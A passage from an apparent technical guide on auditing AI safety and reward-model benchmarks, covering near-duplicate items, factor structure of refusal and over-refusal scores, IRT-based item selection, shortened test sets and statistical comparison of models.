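Sha and Zhao also recomputed the leaderboard's overall ranking with 10,000 random sets of weights. The top model changed in 38% of cases, and 23 different models came first at least once. When the weights stayed close to equal, the top model still changed in 12% of cases. The model that leads with equal weights ranks 441st on MATH, one of the six tests.

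They attribute this instability to redundancy, which is only part of the cause. Redundant scores give one ability extra weight, but if all six scores ranked the models identically, no choice of weights could change the leader. The leader changes because the scores disagree, and Wang's higher figure for the top 10% suggests that they disagree more about the leading models. A low value for the whole panel therefore doesn't mean that the weights are unimportant among those models.

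### Duplicates or a sound test of one trait

A low effective dimensionality can mean that a set is full of duplicates or that it measures one trait well. MATH has a value of 1.3, which Sha and Zhao consider a strength in a focused test. You can't tell which case applies from the number alone, as two hypothetical sets of 100 items show. One has 100 different requests, and the other has ten requests in ten copies each, with identical results for all copies of a request. In both sets, results on different requests correlate at 0.5 because they all reflect one trait.

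| Effective dimensionality | 100 different requests | 10 requests, ten copies each |
|---|---|---|
| Original results | 3.9 | 3.1 |
| After removing the common trait | 100 | 10 |
| After removing the trait, with a panel of 100 models | 50 | 9 |

The original values are almost the same. Copying every item the same number of times does not change the value, because it multiplies all the eigenvalues by the same factor. Only uneven repetition changes it, as in the set of ten items with five identical ones.

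The auditor can separate the two sets clearly by removing the common trait, using the residuals from the Q3 calculation. If the items share only the trait, their residuals are unrelated and the value rises to about the random baseline. Copies still have identical residuals, which keep the value low. The table assumes that the trait levels are known. In practice, the auditor has to estimate them and should again leave the suspected group out of the estimate.

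A cruder method, double-centring, subtracts each model's average as well as each item's. Sha and Zhao report values for three benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Items centred | Items and models centred | Random baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigCodeBench | 28.9 | 62.3 | 135 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 7.9 | 30.8 | 106 |
| Berkeley Function Calling | 1.5 | 3.6 | 98 |

The function-calling items clearly share much more than a model's average explains. Some of what they share could still come from the common trait, because double-centring assumes the trait shifts every item's pass rate equally, which isn't true when items differ in difficulty and discrimination. Even a better model of the trait may not remove all the dependence between items. *AI Cartography* tested six structures on the Open LLM Leaderboard, including one with a general factor and a separate factor for each benchmark, and found that items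 still depended on each other under all of them.

Residuals that stay correlated may come from near-duplicates or from a second behaviour, and the groups found by comparing texts help the auditor tell which. The auditor can also keep one item per text group and recompute the value. In the set of ten items it rises from 3.3 to 6, so the copies had made the set look narrower than it is. In the set with ten copies of each request it stays at 3.1. Those requests measure mostly one trait, but the text groups show that there are ten distinct requests, not 100.

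### Three factors in eight safety benchmarks

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues looked for separate behaviours across benchmarks rather than across items. They estimated a trait level for each of 134 models on each of eight benchmarks, then applied factor analysis, a method for finding a few underlying variables that can reproduce the correlations between benchmarks. They chose three factors, which explained 77% of the variance, compared with 47% for one factor and 69% for two.

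| Factor | Benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and the Adversarial Humanities Benchmark, with OR-Bench-Hard in the opposite direction |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA and Do-Not-Answer |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench and Health-ORSC |

Scores on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench have a correlation of 0.89, so the two are close to interchangeable for ranking these models. A model passes OR-Bench-Hard by answering harmless requests, and scores on it have correlations between −0.67 and −0.77 with scores on the other two. This means that models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones.

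The names of the other two factors are less convincing. Do-Not-Answer consists of harmful requests but falls under the truthfulness factor. AdvBench and Health-ORSC are the only benchmarks in the suite whose scoring relies on matching phrases in the answer, so their factor may partly reflect the scoring rule. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues say that the names summarise which benchmarks go together and do not necessarily describe validated traits.

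A plain average of the eight scores rewards refusal. Five of the benchmarks test whether a model refuses harmful requests, and only OR-Bench-Hard is listed as a test of over-refusal. Suppose a developer makes a model more cautious about all requests, and it gains 10 points on each of the five and loses 10 on OR-Bench-Hard. If the other two scores don't change, the average rises by 5 points, even though the model is no better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

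Reversing the OR-Bench-Hard score makes the average more consistent. When HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard were all scored so that refusal counts as a pass, 25 well-chosen items reproduced the full ranking with a correlation of 0.96, compared with 0.79 before. But the average then measures strictness, so a model that refuses everything comes first. It can be used to describe models but shouldn't be used to rank them by safety. To compare safety, an evaluator can report refusal and over-refusal separately or defend a particular trade-off between them.

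It is also uncertain whether over-refusal is just the other end of strictness. A correlation of −0.7 leaves about half the variance unexplained, and some of that may be skill at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) compared 53 models on 56 benchmarks and also found that models that do better on refusal benchmarks tend to do worse on over-refusal benchmarks. When they fitted a shared trait to pairs of benchmarks, it predicted answers worst for pairs of one refusal and one over-refusal benchmark. However, their shared trait can only raise or lower both pass rates together. They mention reversing scores for some other pairs but not for these, so the poor fit may show only that the two pass rates move in opposite directions.

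Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also have doubts about the number of factors. Their main tests indicated three, but a variant of one test retained two, and by another common criterion no solution fitted closely. They then fitted models with one to four traits directly to the 5,055 items that varied, instead of to benchmark scores. Adding a second trait improved the log-likelihood of held-out models' answers by 14,718, a third added 6,794 and a fourth added 2,286. A criterion that penalises extra parameters was best for the two-trait model. They conclude that at least two traits are well supported, but that they cannot clearly decide between two and three. These results are enough to reject a single safety trait, but not to report a separate score for each of the three factors with much confidence.

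### Different behaviours inside one benchmark

A single benchmark can also measure more than one behaviour. Ai2's *BenchMIRT* (2026) fits an IRT model with several traits to individual prompts. Ai2 applied it to 100 open models and more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks, without specifying what each benchmark was meant to measure. The analysis found two main traits, which Ai2 calls safety and general reasoning.

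Scores on WildJailbreak's harmful prompts tracked safety, while scores on its harmless prompts, which test for over-refusal, tracked general reasoning more closely. The overall score doesn't show this difference, because only 250 of the 2,250 prompts are harmless. It correlates strongly with the safety trait (0.90, ignoring sign) and barely with reasoning (0.14), and a model that refused everything would still score 89%. XSTest, which has roughly equal numbers of both kinds of prompt, correlates moderately with both traits.

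Some whole benchmarks in safety suites hardly measured the safety trait. BBQ, a test of social stereotypes, correlated at 0.85 with general reasoning and close to zero with safety. WMDP, which tests for dangerous knowledge and counts a lack of it as a pass, correlated at −0.89 with reasoning. An average that includes WMDP therefore gives credit to weaker models. Ai2 notes that the traits depend on the choice of benchmarks, and that all the models had been released by March 2025. In newer models, refusing harmless prompts may have less to do with reasoning ability.

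HarmBench has a similar problem with its 100 copyright prompts, such as requests for song lyrics. Ai2 found them much less aligned with safety than the rest. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar conclusion from 81 models and 398 HarmBench items. It modelled direct requests, requests with added context and copyright requests as separate traits. The direct and contextual traits correlated at 0.79, but the copyright trait correlated with them at only 0.45 and 0.60. Stewart and colleagues suggest that the copyright results depend mostly on whether a model has memorised the text, since a model that doesn't know the lyrics passes without refusing.

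Log-loss penalises a model for giving low probability to what happened. On held-out answers, it was 0.322 for the best model with one trait and 0.258 for the best with three. Without the copyright items, adding traits helped much less, with a log-loss of 0.293 for one trait and 0.278 for two.

Near-duplicates could account for part of even this gain. Stewart and colleagues held out random answers rather than whole groups of items, so the data used for fitting could include a model's answers to close rewordings of a held-out item. An additional trait might then improve the predictions by capturing a template instead of a behaviour. They also found that the item correlations had several eigenvalues above those of random data, but ten identical items alone produce an eigenvalue of 10. Both tests would be more convincing with one item per text group, or with whole groups held out. Stewart and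 colleagues claim only that one trait is too few.

### Overlap between whole benchmarks

Evaluators can check several benchmarks for overlap by correlating the model rankings that the benchmarks produce. Zhang and colleagues define a benchmark's redundancy as its average rank correlation with all the others in its field. Sha and Zhao treat a correlation above 0.9 between two benchmarks as a sign of redundancy, and recommend that a new benchmark stay below 0.7 with every existing one. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench correlate at 0.89, which is just below Sha and Zhao's threshold for redundancy but above their limit for a new benchmark.

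Labels are a poor guide to whether benchmarks measure different behaviours. Desai and colleagues grouped benchmarks by the concept they are meant to measure and found that safety benchmarks in the same group often correlated weakly. For refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe content, many correlations were close to zero or negative. Tests of different capabilities, such as knowledge and reasoning, often correlated as strongly as tests of the same capability. Two refusal benchmarks may measure different things, although HarmBench and SORRY-Bench do not seem to.

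A low correlation can also come from noise. If only half the variance in each of two scores reflects real differences between models, the expected correlation is 0.5 even when both measure the same trait. Such noise is likely in benchmarks that nearly every model passes. In Stewart and colleagues' data, three of the four sets that might measure refusal had average pass rates between 92% and 94%, so their rankings of the models depend on relatively few failures. Before treating such a set as a measure of a separate behaviour, an auditor can split it into two halves, without dividing any text group, and correlate the halves. If the halves correlate no more strongly with each other than with another benchmark, there is no evidence that the set measures anything different.

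High correlations need a similar check, because general capability can make unrelated benchmarks look redundant. Desai and colleagues suggest removing the largest common direction from the scores before comparing them, though they haven't tried it. For safety benchmarks that direction might be strictness, in which case removing it would remove most of what HarmBench and SORRY-Bench have in common. It would be safer to adjust for an independent measure of capability, such as a reasoning score.

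Sha and Zhao advise keeping both benchmarks when their scores have a strong negative correlation. In the current panel, HarmBench scores predict OR-Bench-Hard scores fairly well, and models that score higher on one tend to score lower on the other. But developers are trying to build models that refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones, and an evaluator who dropped OR-Bench-Hard as redundant couldn't tell whether they had succeeded.

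## Removing or reweighting repeated items

How to treat repeated items depends on the problem they cause. If they distort the score, an auditor can correct the average and keep every item. If they waste money, the auditor can look for a shorter set that gives the same results. Permanently deleting the extra copies makes the most sense when other people will run the set, because they will probably take a plain average regardless of the instructions.

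Shortening a set to save money can conflict with removing repetition. In the hypothetical phishing set from the first section, the gap between the two models falls from 20 points to about 1 when the repeated request is counted once. A short set meant to save money should reproduce the 20-point gap, while one meant to remove repetition should reproduce the smaller gap. Most published methods for shortening benchmarks are designed to save money and are judged against the full set's scores, so a good result doesn't mean that the repetition is gone.

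Deleting copies also makes each surviving item count for more, so evaluators should look for faulty items first. In *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) flag items whose results correlate weakly or negatively with the other items or with the total score, and experts then read the flagged items. Across nine benchmarks, the highest share of flagged items with real flaws was 84%. On GSM8K, the model DeepSeek-R1 moved from third-lowest to second place after the invalid questions were dealt with.

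The method assumes that all items measure one trait in the same direction, so it would flag good items as faulty in a set that mixes harmful and harmless requests. Copies can also hide a fault, because ten copies of a broken item give matching results. To avoid both problems, an auditor can run the method separately for each kind of request, using one item from each group of near-duplicates.

### Keeping one item per group

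The auditor keeps one item from each group found by the text search and averages the results. Keeping the hardest wording of every request lowers the score, and keeping the item with the highest estimated discrimination tends to select items whose estimates are too high by chance. Picking at random avoids both biases. The auditor should pick the items before seeing the results of the models under test.

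Keeping one item per group is less precise than averaging all the group's answers, but the loss is small when the intraclass correlation is high or most groups contain a single item. In *FUSE*, keeping one query per group would leave 162 of the 200 queries, while averaging within groups over all 200 is at most as precise as 169 independent items. In *DiagnosticIQ*, keeping one question per rule would cut the set by 98% but lose about a tenth of the evidence.

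### Keeping every item and weighting each group once

If the answers already exist, deleting them saves nothing. The auditor can average within each group and then across groups, which gives every item a weight of 1 / (number of groups × size of its group). This corrects the repetition but still lets the number of groups decide how much each kind of harm counts. An evaluator who has a view on that can set the shares directly:

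item weight = W / (k × m),

where W is the share of the score that the harm category should have, k is the number of groups in the category, and m is the size of the item's group.

Suppose a set has 40 prompts about weapons, in eight groups of five, and five unrelated prompts about self-harm. In a plain average, the weapons prompts make up 89% of the score. If each category should count for half, each weapons prompt gets a weight of 0.5 / (8 × 5) = 0.0125 and each self-harm prompt gets 0.5 / 5 = 0.1.

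Unequal weights make the score somewhat less precise. If w is the total weight of a group and all group averages are equally variable, the weighted score is as precise as a plain average of 1 / (sum of w²) groups. Here that is 12.3 groups, compared with the actual 13. But if the five self-harm prompts were rewordings of one request, that request would make up half the score and the figure would drop to 3.6. The only remedy then would be to write more requests about self-harm.

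Reweighting items can change model rankings. *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks* (2024) clustered items by how models performed on them, then scored models on one representative item per cluster or with weights based on the distances between items. Some models moved by up to five places. These clusters also contain unrelated items that the same models tend to get right or wrong, so repetition may not explain all of the movement.

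### Selecting the most informative items

The remaining methods are meant to cut evaluation costs. They need a response matrix from earlier models to select k items for testing later ones. Two use item information (also called Fisher information), which is highest for items that discriminate sharply at a model's trait level. Spagliardi and colleagues tested both on safety sets.

Total information adds up each item's information over all models in the panel and takes the k items with the highest sums. Marginal information builds the set one item at a time. At each step it adds the item that most reduces

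sum over models of 1 / √(information collected so far at the model's trait level),

which is the sum of their standard errors.

The total rule and the marginal rule can select very different items. Suppose nine models have θ = 0 and one very strict model has θ = 3. All items have a discrimination of 2 and a difficulty of either 0 or 3. An item of difficulty 0 gives each of the nine models an information of 1 and the strict model only 0.01, while an item of difficulty 3 does the reverse. The totals are 9.01 and 1.09, so the total rule selects every item of difficulty 0 before any of difficulty 3. The marginal rule also starts with an item of difficulty 0, but it then selects one of difficulty 3, because this reduces the sum of the standard errors to 10.0, whereas a second item of difficulty 0 would reduce it only to 13.5. The marginal rule is therefore the better choice for a safety set, where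 the strictest models are often the ones of interest.

A variant of the marginal rule sorts the items into four bins by difficulty and takes from each bin in turn.

### Selecting representative items

Anchor Points selects items that can represent others. The original method uses the probabilities that models assign to each answer option, which aren't available for many commercial models, so Spagliardi and colleagues adapted it to pass/fail results. They define the distance between two items as 1 minus the correlation of their results across models. A clustering algorithm then picks k items so that the total distance from every item to its nearest pick is as small as possible. Each pick gets a weight equal to the number of items it represents.

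Copies of one item are almost no distance apart, so they usually end up in one cluster with a single representative. But that representative is weighted to reproduce the average over the full set, so a request with twenty rewordings still counts at least twenty times. An auditor who wants to correct the average should instead weight each representative by the number of text groups it represents.

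DISCO picks the items on which models disagree most. In the pass/fail version, these are the items with pass rates closest to 50%. DISCO does nothing to filter out copies, so if half the models in the panel pass a request, it puts all the rewordings of that request at the top of the list together.

EssenceBench, the method of Wang and colleagues, starts with the text and correlation filter described earlier and then searches for a good subset by trial and error:

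1. Draw many random subsets of k items.
2. For each subset, fit a curve that predicts a model's full score from its subset score, and measure the error on models left out of the fit.
3. Combine pairs of good subsets by taking each item's status, in or out, from either parent at random. Change a few items at random, restore the size to k, and repeat for many generations.
4. Estimate how much each item contributes to the predictions of the best subsets. Search again among the items that contribute most, among those that contribute least, and among a random selection, and keep the best result.

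On GSM8K, 50 items chosen this way predicted full scores with a typical error of 2.8 points, compared with 3.7 for random items. With 500 items, the errors were 0.4 points for chosen items and 1.0 for random ones. The filter helped most in small subsets. Wang and colleagues tested only capability benchmarks, and their search still selects items to predict the score on the original set, including its copies.

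An evaluator who can run only some of many benchmarks faces the same choice between information and representativeness. *Submodular Benchmark Selection* (2026) recommends choosing for coverage, so that the selected benchmarks predict the others well.

### Choosing items for each model

An adaptive test gives each model different items. It starts from a neutral estimate, usually θ = 0, and gives the model an item that is informative at that level. After each answer, it updates the estimate and uses it to choose the next item, so a strict model soon gets hard items and a lax one gets easy items.

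An adaptive test can stop after a fixed number of items or when the standard error is low enough. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* uses the second rule, with a minimum of 30 items and a maximum of 500, and picks each item at random from the five most informative so that tests don't all rely on the same few. On HellaSwag, it estimated trait levels with an average error of 0.157 from about 41 items, compared with 0.240 from 100 random items.

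When a test happens to use several near-duplicates, the standard error looks smaller than it is, and the stopping rule ends the test too soon. Choosing at random among the top five items doesn't prevent this if all five are near-duplicates.

### Keeping similar items out of the same test

Selecting items for high discrimination can favour duplicates, because rewordings that dominate a set get inflated discrimination estimates. A rule that ranks items by information would put all of these rewordings ahead of other items whose true discrimination is just as high. A 25-item test could end up as one request in 25 wordings. If a set contains only a few rewordings, their discrimination estimates fall instead, and the rule may leave the request out.

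In educational testing, developers mark pairs of questions that should not appear together as "enemy items", either because they are too similar or because one gives away the answer to the other. For a safety set, the auditor can treat items in the same text group as enemies and, whenever the selection rule picks one, remove the rest of its group from the pool. This works for fixed and adaptive tests. The auditor should also fit the item response model to one item per group, because otherwise the remaining item keeps its inflated discrimination.

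A complete ban may be too strict if the items in a group differ in useful ways. An alternative is to credit each additional copy only with the information it adds. With a true discrimination of 1.5 and the group variance v = 0.64 from the earlier example, the first copy adds 0.41, the second 0.24 and the third 0.16. A fresh item like the first would add 0.41 again, so selecting a second copy would make sense only when the remaining fresh items are much weaker. For items that share only a device, such as a fictional story, it makes more sense to limit their number than to ban them.

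Discrimination also seems to be the least reliable item value. Ramprasath, in *How Many Items Do You Really Need?*, fitted the two-parameter model to six benchmarks with 42 to 91 models each. A few items got discriminations above 100, and in two of the benchmarks fewer than 5% of the items supplied over 80% of the information. On MMLU, 28 of 565 items, selected by information, reproduced the model ranking with a correlation above 0.95, but the discriminations had been estimated from the same models. On BBQ, the test of social stereotypes, a fifth of the items selected this way gave a correlation of only 0.63, against 0.58 for a random fifth. Ramprasath suggests that BBQ measures several kinds of bias, which no single trait can summarise.

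*Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* tested held-out models and kept half of the items in each set. On MMLU, selecting items with a difficulty-only model reproduced the ranking perfectly in the median case. Adding discrimination lowered the median correlation to 0.83. The difference was smaller on the mathematics test, 0.97 against 0.95.

### Six safety sets, shortened

Spagliardi and colleagues compared these methods on six safety sets. They had results from 77 to 82 models for four of the sets, and from 29 models for SafetyBench and the biology part of WMDP. In each trial they held out ten models at random, selected items using the other models, and computed the rank correlation between the ten models' results on those items and their scores on the full set. They averaged the correlation over 70 to 100 trials. The table gives the two subset sizes they report for each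 set.

| Set (items) | Subset size | Adaptive | Marginal information | Marginal, by difficulty bin | Total information | Anchor Points | DISCO | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 (5,694) | 6 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.73 |
| | 38 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Anthropic Red Team (1,000) | 51 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
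| | 260 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| HarmBench (400) | 9 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| | 17 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| SafetyBench (11,435) | 68 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.79 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| | over 3,000 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.97 |
| SimpleSafetyTests (100) | 20 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.75 |
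| | 63 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| WMDP, biology (1,273) | 78 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| | 234 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 |

Adaptive selection reached 0.90 with 80% to 99.9% fewer items on every set except SafetyBench. The choice of sizes somewhat favors adaptive selection, because one size for each set is the smallest at which it reached 0.90, and the other is the last one tried before random selection matched it (except for SafetyBench, where the search stopped at about 3,000 items).

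Two rankings can also differ noticeably and still have a correlation of about 0.90. With ten models, swapping the first with the second, the third with the fourth, and so on changes every model's rank but gives a correlation of 0.94. Swapping only two models that are three places apart gives 0.89.

On HarmBench, 17 random items did slightly better than 17 adaptive ones, and only Anchor Points beat the random items. Spagliardi and colleagues suggest that any method can shorten this set easily because the models differ so little on it. On SafetyBench, random selection passed a correlation of 0.90 with about 556 items, while adaptive selection was still at 0.82 with over 3,000. Random items scored with the same item response model also reached 0.97, so the problem seems to be which items the information rules picked. The discrimination estimates for more than 11,000 items came from only 19 models,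 so the rules may have picked mostly noise. Selection still helped in very short tests, where 19 chosen items gave a correlation of about 0.71, compared with 0.46 for 19 random ones.

The AIR-Bench result shows that a ranking is weak evidence of coverage. The set spans 314 risk categories, and six items can cover at most six of them. The result also doesn't establish that the other 5,688 items are near-duplicates, because distinct requests that all measure strictness would produce the same result.

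### Short tests for three traits

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used a larger panel of models and a stricter comparison. They selected items using three quarters of the models, then used those items to predict the full scores of the remaining quarter, repeating this for 20 random splits. They compared the selected items with 100 random sets that had the same number of items from each benchmark and went through the same prediction step, so any advantage had to come from the choice of items.

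Each of the three factors described in the previous section has its own fixed 25-item test. Together, these 75 items make up less than 2% of the suite. The errors are typical errors in predicted scores, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Test | Error, chosen items | Error, random items | Rank correlation, chosen | Rank correlation, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | 0.047 | 0.062 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
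| Truthfulness | 0.041 | 0.048 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Contextual harm | 0.065 | 0.067 | 0.89 | 0.87 |

The choice of items clearly helped for strictness and truthfulness but hardly at all for contextual harm. An error of 0.047, or almost five percentage points, is small enough to detect that a training run has made a model much laxer, but too large to compare two models that both refuse nearly everything.

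Very short adaptive tests did well. About ten items per benchmark predicted scores on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard with 18% to 34% less error than ten random items, and ranked the models with correlations of 0.92 to 0.94. With 25 items the advantage shrank to between 4% and 21%, and with 50 items random selection did as well or better on five of the eight benchmarks. For the average score across all eight, with the over-refusal score reversed, 25 adaptive items had 22% less error than 25 random ones. Random selection needed about 55 items to match them, and beyond 100 items there was no clear difference. The fixed test stopped outperforming random selection sooner, at around 50 items.

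Neither Fonseca Rivera and colleagues nor Spagliardi and colleagues barred near-duplicates from appearing together in their short tests, so some items may repeat each other. An enemy rule, which keeps near-duplicates out of the same test, might improve the results.

### How good is a random subset?

Larger comparisons on other benchmarks also favour random selection unless the subset is very small. *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* (Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta, 2025) measured how far apart two models' scores on the full benchmark must be for a subset to rank them correctly at least 80% of the time. No selection method reached that rate with ten items for models 3.5 points apart on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Ranking similar models correctly often took 250 items, and random selection was about as good as the other methods at that size.

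*Random Is Almost Enough?* (Ling, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) compared methods for choosing subsets on 70 benchmarks. On the 44 text benchmarks, scores from random subsets containing 2% to 50% of the items differed from full-set scores by 3.5 points on average. The average error was 3.7 points for tinyBenchmarks, which picks items near the centres of clusters from an item response model, and 6.5 points for Anchor Points. This is consistent with Anchor Points ranking models well on HarmBench, because a method can order models well and still get their scores wrong.

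Random selection has a weakness, which is that an occasional draw is much too easy or too hard. Models tend to fail the same items, so a bad draw shifts all of their scores in the same direction. Ling and colleagues show that the standard deviation of this shared shift is

s = σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/M) × √((N − k) / (k(N − 1))),

where σ is the standard deviation of a model's results across items, ρ the average correlation between two models' results, M the number of models, N the size of the full set and k the size of the subset. With 50 items out of 500, σ = 0.4 and ρ = 0.3, s is 2.9 points even with an unlimited number of models. Testing more models doesn't reveal a bad draw or cancel it out. A rank correlation wouldn't reveal it either, because a shift that affects all models equally leaves their order unchanged.

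Their remedy, BestRand, draws a random pool of items several times larger than the final set and runs a few cheap models on it. It draws many random subsets from the pool and keeps the one where the models' scores are closest to their scores on the whole pool. This reduced the average error on the text benchmarks from 3.5 to 2.9 points. For a safety set, an auditor can draw the pool with one item per group, so that the chosen subset approximates the corrected average instead of the original one. The method also doesn't require estimating item discriminations.

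### Reasons to keep the repeated items

Rewordings can show that a model refuses inconsistently. In the earlier example of ten requests in five wordings each, the model passed 80% of the items but refused every wording of only six requests (60%). An attacker can try several wordings, so the 60% may matter more than the 80%. A set with one wording per request would still give 80% on average but hide the inconsistency. An evaluator can keep the rewordings as a separate test and report the share of requests the model refuses in every wording. The number of wordings has to be the same for all models and requests, since each additional wording gives the model another chance to fail.

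Short sets can also miss rare failures. If a model fails five of 500 items, a random subset of 50 has a 59% chance of containing none of the five. Selecting items by information or disagreement may miss more of these failures, because it avoids items that nearly all earlier models passed. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* removes items with a pass rate above 95% before testing begins. This makes sense for ranking models, but a safety evaluator may care most about the one model that fails such an item. Evaluators can run the short set often during development and the full set before release. They can also keep a list of critical items that every model must answer, and report failures on those items separately from the score.

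The money saved may not be worth this risk. Spagliardi and colleagues spent about $100 to collect nearly 370,000 answers from 29 models on all of SafetyBench and WMDP's biology questions. They recommend their methods for evaluations that people will repeat many times or that need expensive judging, and the full set for one-off tests.

A subset that reproduces the full ranking also reproduces its bias, so there is reason to correct the average before choosing items. The correction may matter more than the choice. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues reversed the over-refusal score in their average of eight benchmarks, the rank correlation from 25 random items rose from 0.65 to 0.82. None of their selection methods improved the result as much. Repetition can be handled in the same order. If the auditor first counts each group of near-duplicates once and then selects items to match that score,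 the subset need not reproduce the bias from repetition.

Item values can change as new models are released. A request that separated models well in 2024 may no longer do so once every developer has trained against it. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* estimated item values for ARC from models released before May 2024 and tested them on later ones. With the strictest stopping rule, the average error in trait level was 0.126, compared with 0.084 for a random split of models and only 0.091 when one whole family of models was left out. *Submodular Benchmark Selection* says that how quickly a selection becomes outdated is an open question, and suggests running the full set from time to time. A published short set may become outdated faster, because developers can train on 75 items more easily than on 5,000.

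### Testing a shortened set

An auditor should test a shortened set on models that were not used to select it, preferably newer ones. Spagliardi et al. and Fonseca Rivera et al. split their models at random, so a held-out model may have been closely related to models in the selection panel. Splitting by release date and keeping each model family on one side of the split better matches how people will use the set. The target should be the score the evaluator wants, with the chosen weights for groups and harm categories, rather than the plain average by default.

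The auditor should report the average and largest errors in score as well as rank correlation, since a shared shift can push every model over or under a safety threshold without changing their order. Yauney and colleagues measure the smallest gap between two models at which the short set can be trusted to order them. When they compared models of similar size using 25 items from MMLU-Pro, 51% of the pairs were too close to order reliably.

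A set long enough for an overall score may be far too short for a breakdown by harm, so the evaluator has to repeat the same checks for each harm category they plan to report. A 25-item test with ten categories has two or three items in each, so a single failure moves a category's score by 33 to 50 points. Even 40 independent items leave a margin of about ±9 points at a pass rate of 90%.

Last, the auditor compares the selected set's errors with those of at least 100 random subsets of the same size, each with the same number of items from each category and no more than one from each group. If the selected set's errors aren't lower than those of most random subsets, a random subset will do as well and won't depend on estimates from an old panel of models.

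## Comparing reward models on sets with repeated items

A reward model passes a comparison if its score r for the better answer, known as the chosen one, is higher than its score for the worse answer, known as the rejected one:

r(prompt, chosen) > r(prompt, rejected).

Accuracy is the share of comparisons in which the reward model scores the chosen answer above the rejected one, and random guessing gives 50%. In safety comparisons, the chosen answer is a refusal if the request is harmful and a helpful reply if it is harmless.

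Each item combines a prompt with two answers, so a developer can make more items from one prompt by adding answers or rewriting the existing ones in another style. Developers also reuse prompts from older sets, often with the old judgement of which answer is better. The natural way to group items in such a set is therefore by prompt.

### RewardBench and the sets that followed it

*RewardBench* (2024) was the first widely used set of this kind, with comparisons in chat, reasoning and safety. Within a year, the best reward models scored 95% on it.

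*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tests whether reward models judge the content of an answer or its style. It presents each chosen and each rejected answer in three styles: concise, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting (headings, lists and bold type). Pairing every chosen version with every rejected version gives nine comparisons per prompt. Three are "easy" because the chosen answer has the more elaborate style, three are "normal" because the styles match, and three are "hard" because the rejected answer has the more elaborate style. The best reward model in the original tests scored 89% on the easy comparisons, 75% on the normal ones and 47% on the hard ones.

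The set has 1,327 prompts, which make 11,943 comparisons. Of the 441 safety prompts, 284 are harmful and 157 only look harmful. The official score weights each kind by its number of examples, as Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) explain in *Patterning in Practice*. A reward model that always preferred refusals would therefore get 64% on safety.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) changed the prompts and the format. About 70% of its 1,865 prompts are previously unreleased questions from real users, although the safety prompts come from an existing set, CoCoNot. Most items have one correct answer and three wrong ones, and a reward model passes only if it scores the correct answer highest.

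RM-Bench draws on the same pool of prompts as RewardBench, so an evaluator who averages the two sets counts some prompts twice. Across 17 reward models that Malik and colleagues trained, scores on the two sets correlated at 0.98. Shared prompts are probably not the main reason for this high correlation, because RewardBench 2 correlated almost as strongly with both sets (0.97 with RewardBench and 0.96 with RM-Bench). The 17 models also included three very poor ones, which raise all three correlations.

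### The fall of 20 points

Reward models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on RewardBench. The gap has several possible explanations, so it does not prove that the older set was full of repeated items.

Guessing scores 25% with four answers instead of 50% with two, and good models lose points too. If each of the three wrong answers beats the correct one 5% of the time, a wrong answer ranks first in at most 15% of cases. The new format alone could therefore lower a score of 95% to as low as 85%. For a model that scored 90%, it could account for the whole 20-point drop.

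RewardBench 2 also covers harder subjects. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2, one of the leaders on RewardBench, averages 75.3% over the six parts of the new set. It scores only 37.5% on following precise instructions, such as answering without the letter "u", and would average 82.9% without that part. It scores 96.9% on safety, and every model in the published list of leaders scores at least 88% on that part, so the drop in scores from RewardBench is mostly due to other skills.

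Developers may also have tuned their reward models to RewardBench. Malik and colleagues suspect this because scores on the two sets agree less closely for other developers' models than for their own. But tuning can't explain most of the gap, because scores also fell by 15 to 27 points for their own models, excluding the three very poor ones, and they hadn't tuned these models for either benchmark.

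Repetition could add to the gap if the repeated items in RewardBench were easier than the rest, or if reward models had trained on close copies of them. The size of the gap can't show whether either is true.

### Is 90% better than 88%?

Suppose reward model A gets 90% of the RM-Bench safety comparisons right and reward model B gets 88%. With nine comparisons for each of 441 prompts, there are 3,969 comparisons. Treating them as independent gives

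standard error of the difference = √(0.90 × 0.10 / 3,969 + 0.88 × 0.12 / 3,969) = 0.70 points,

so z = 2.0 / 0.70, or about 2.8. A gap that large would occur by chance less than once in 200 times if the models were equally good.

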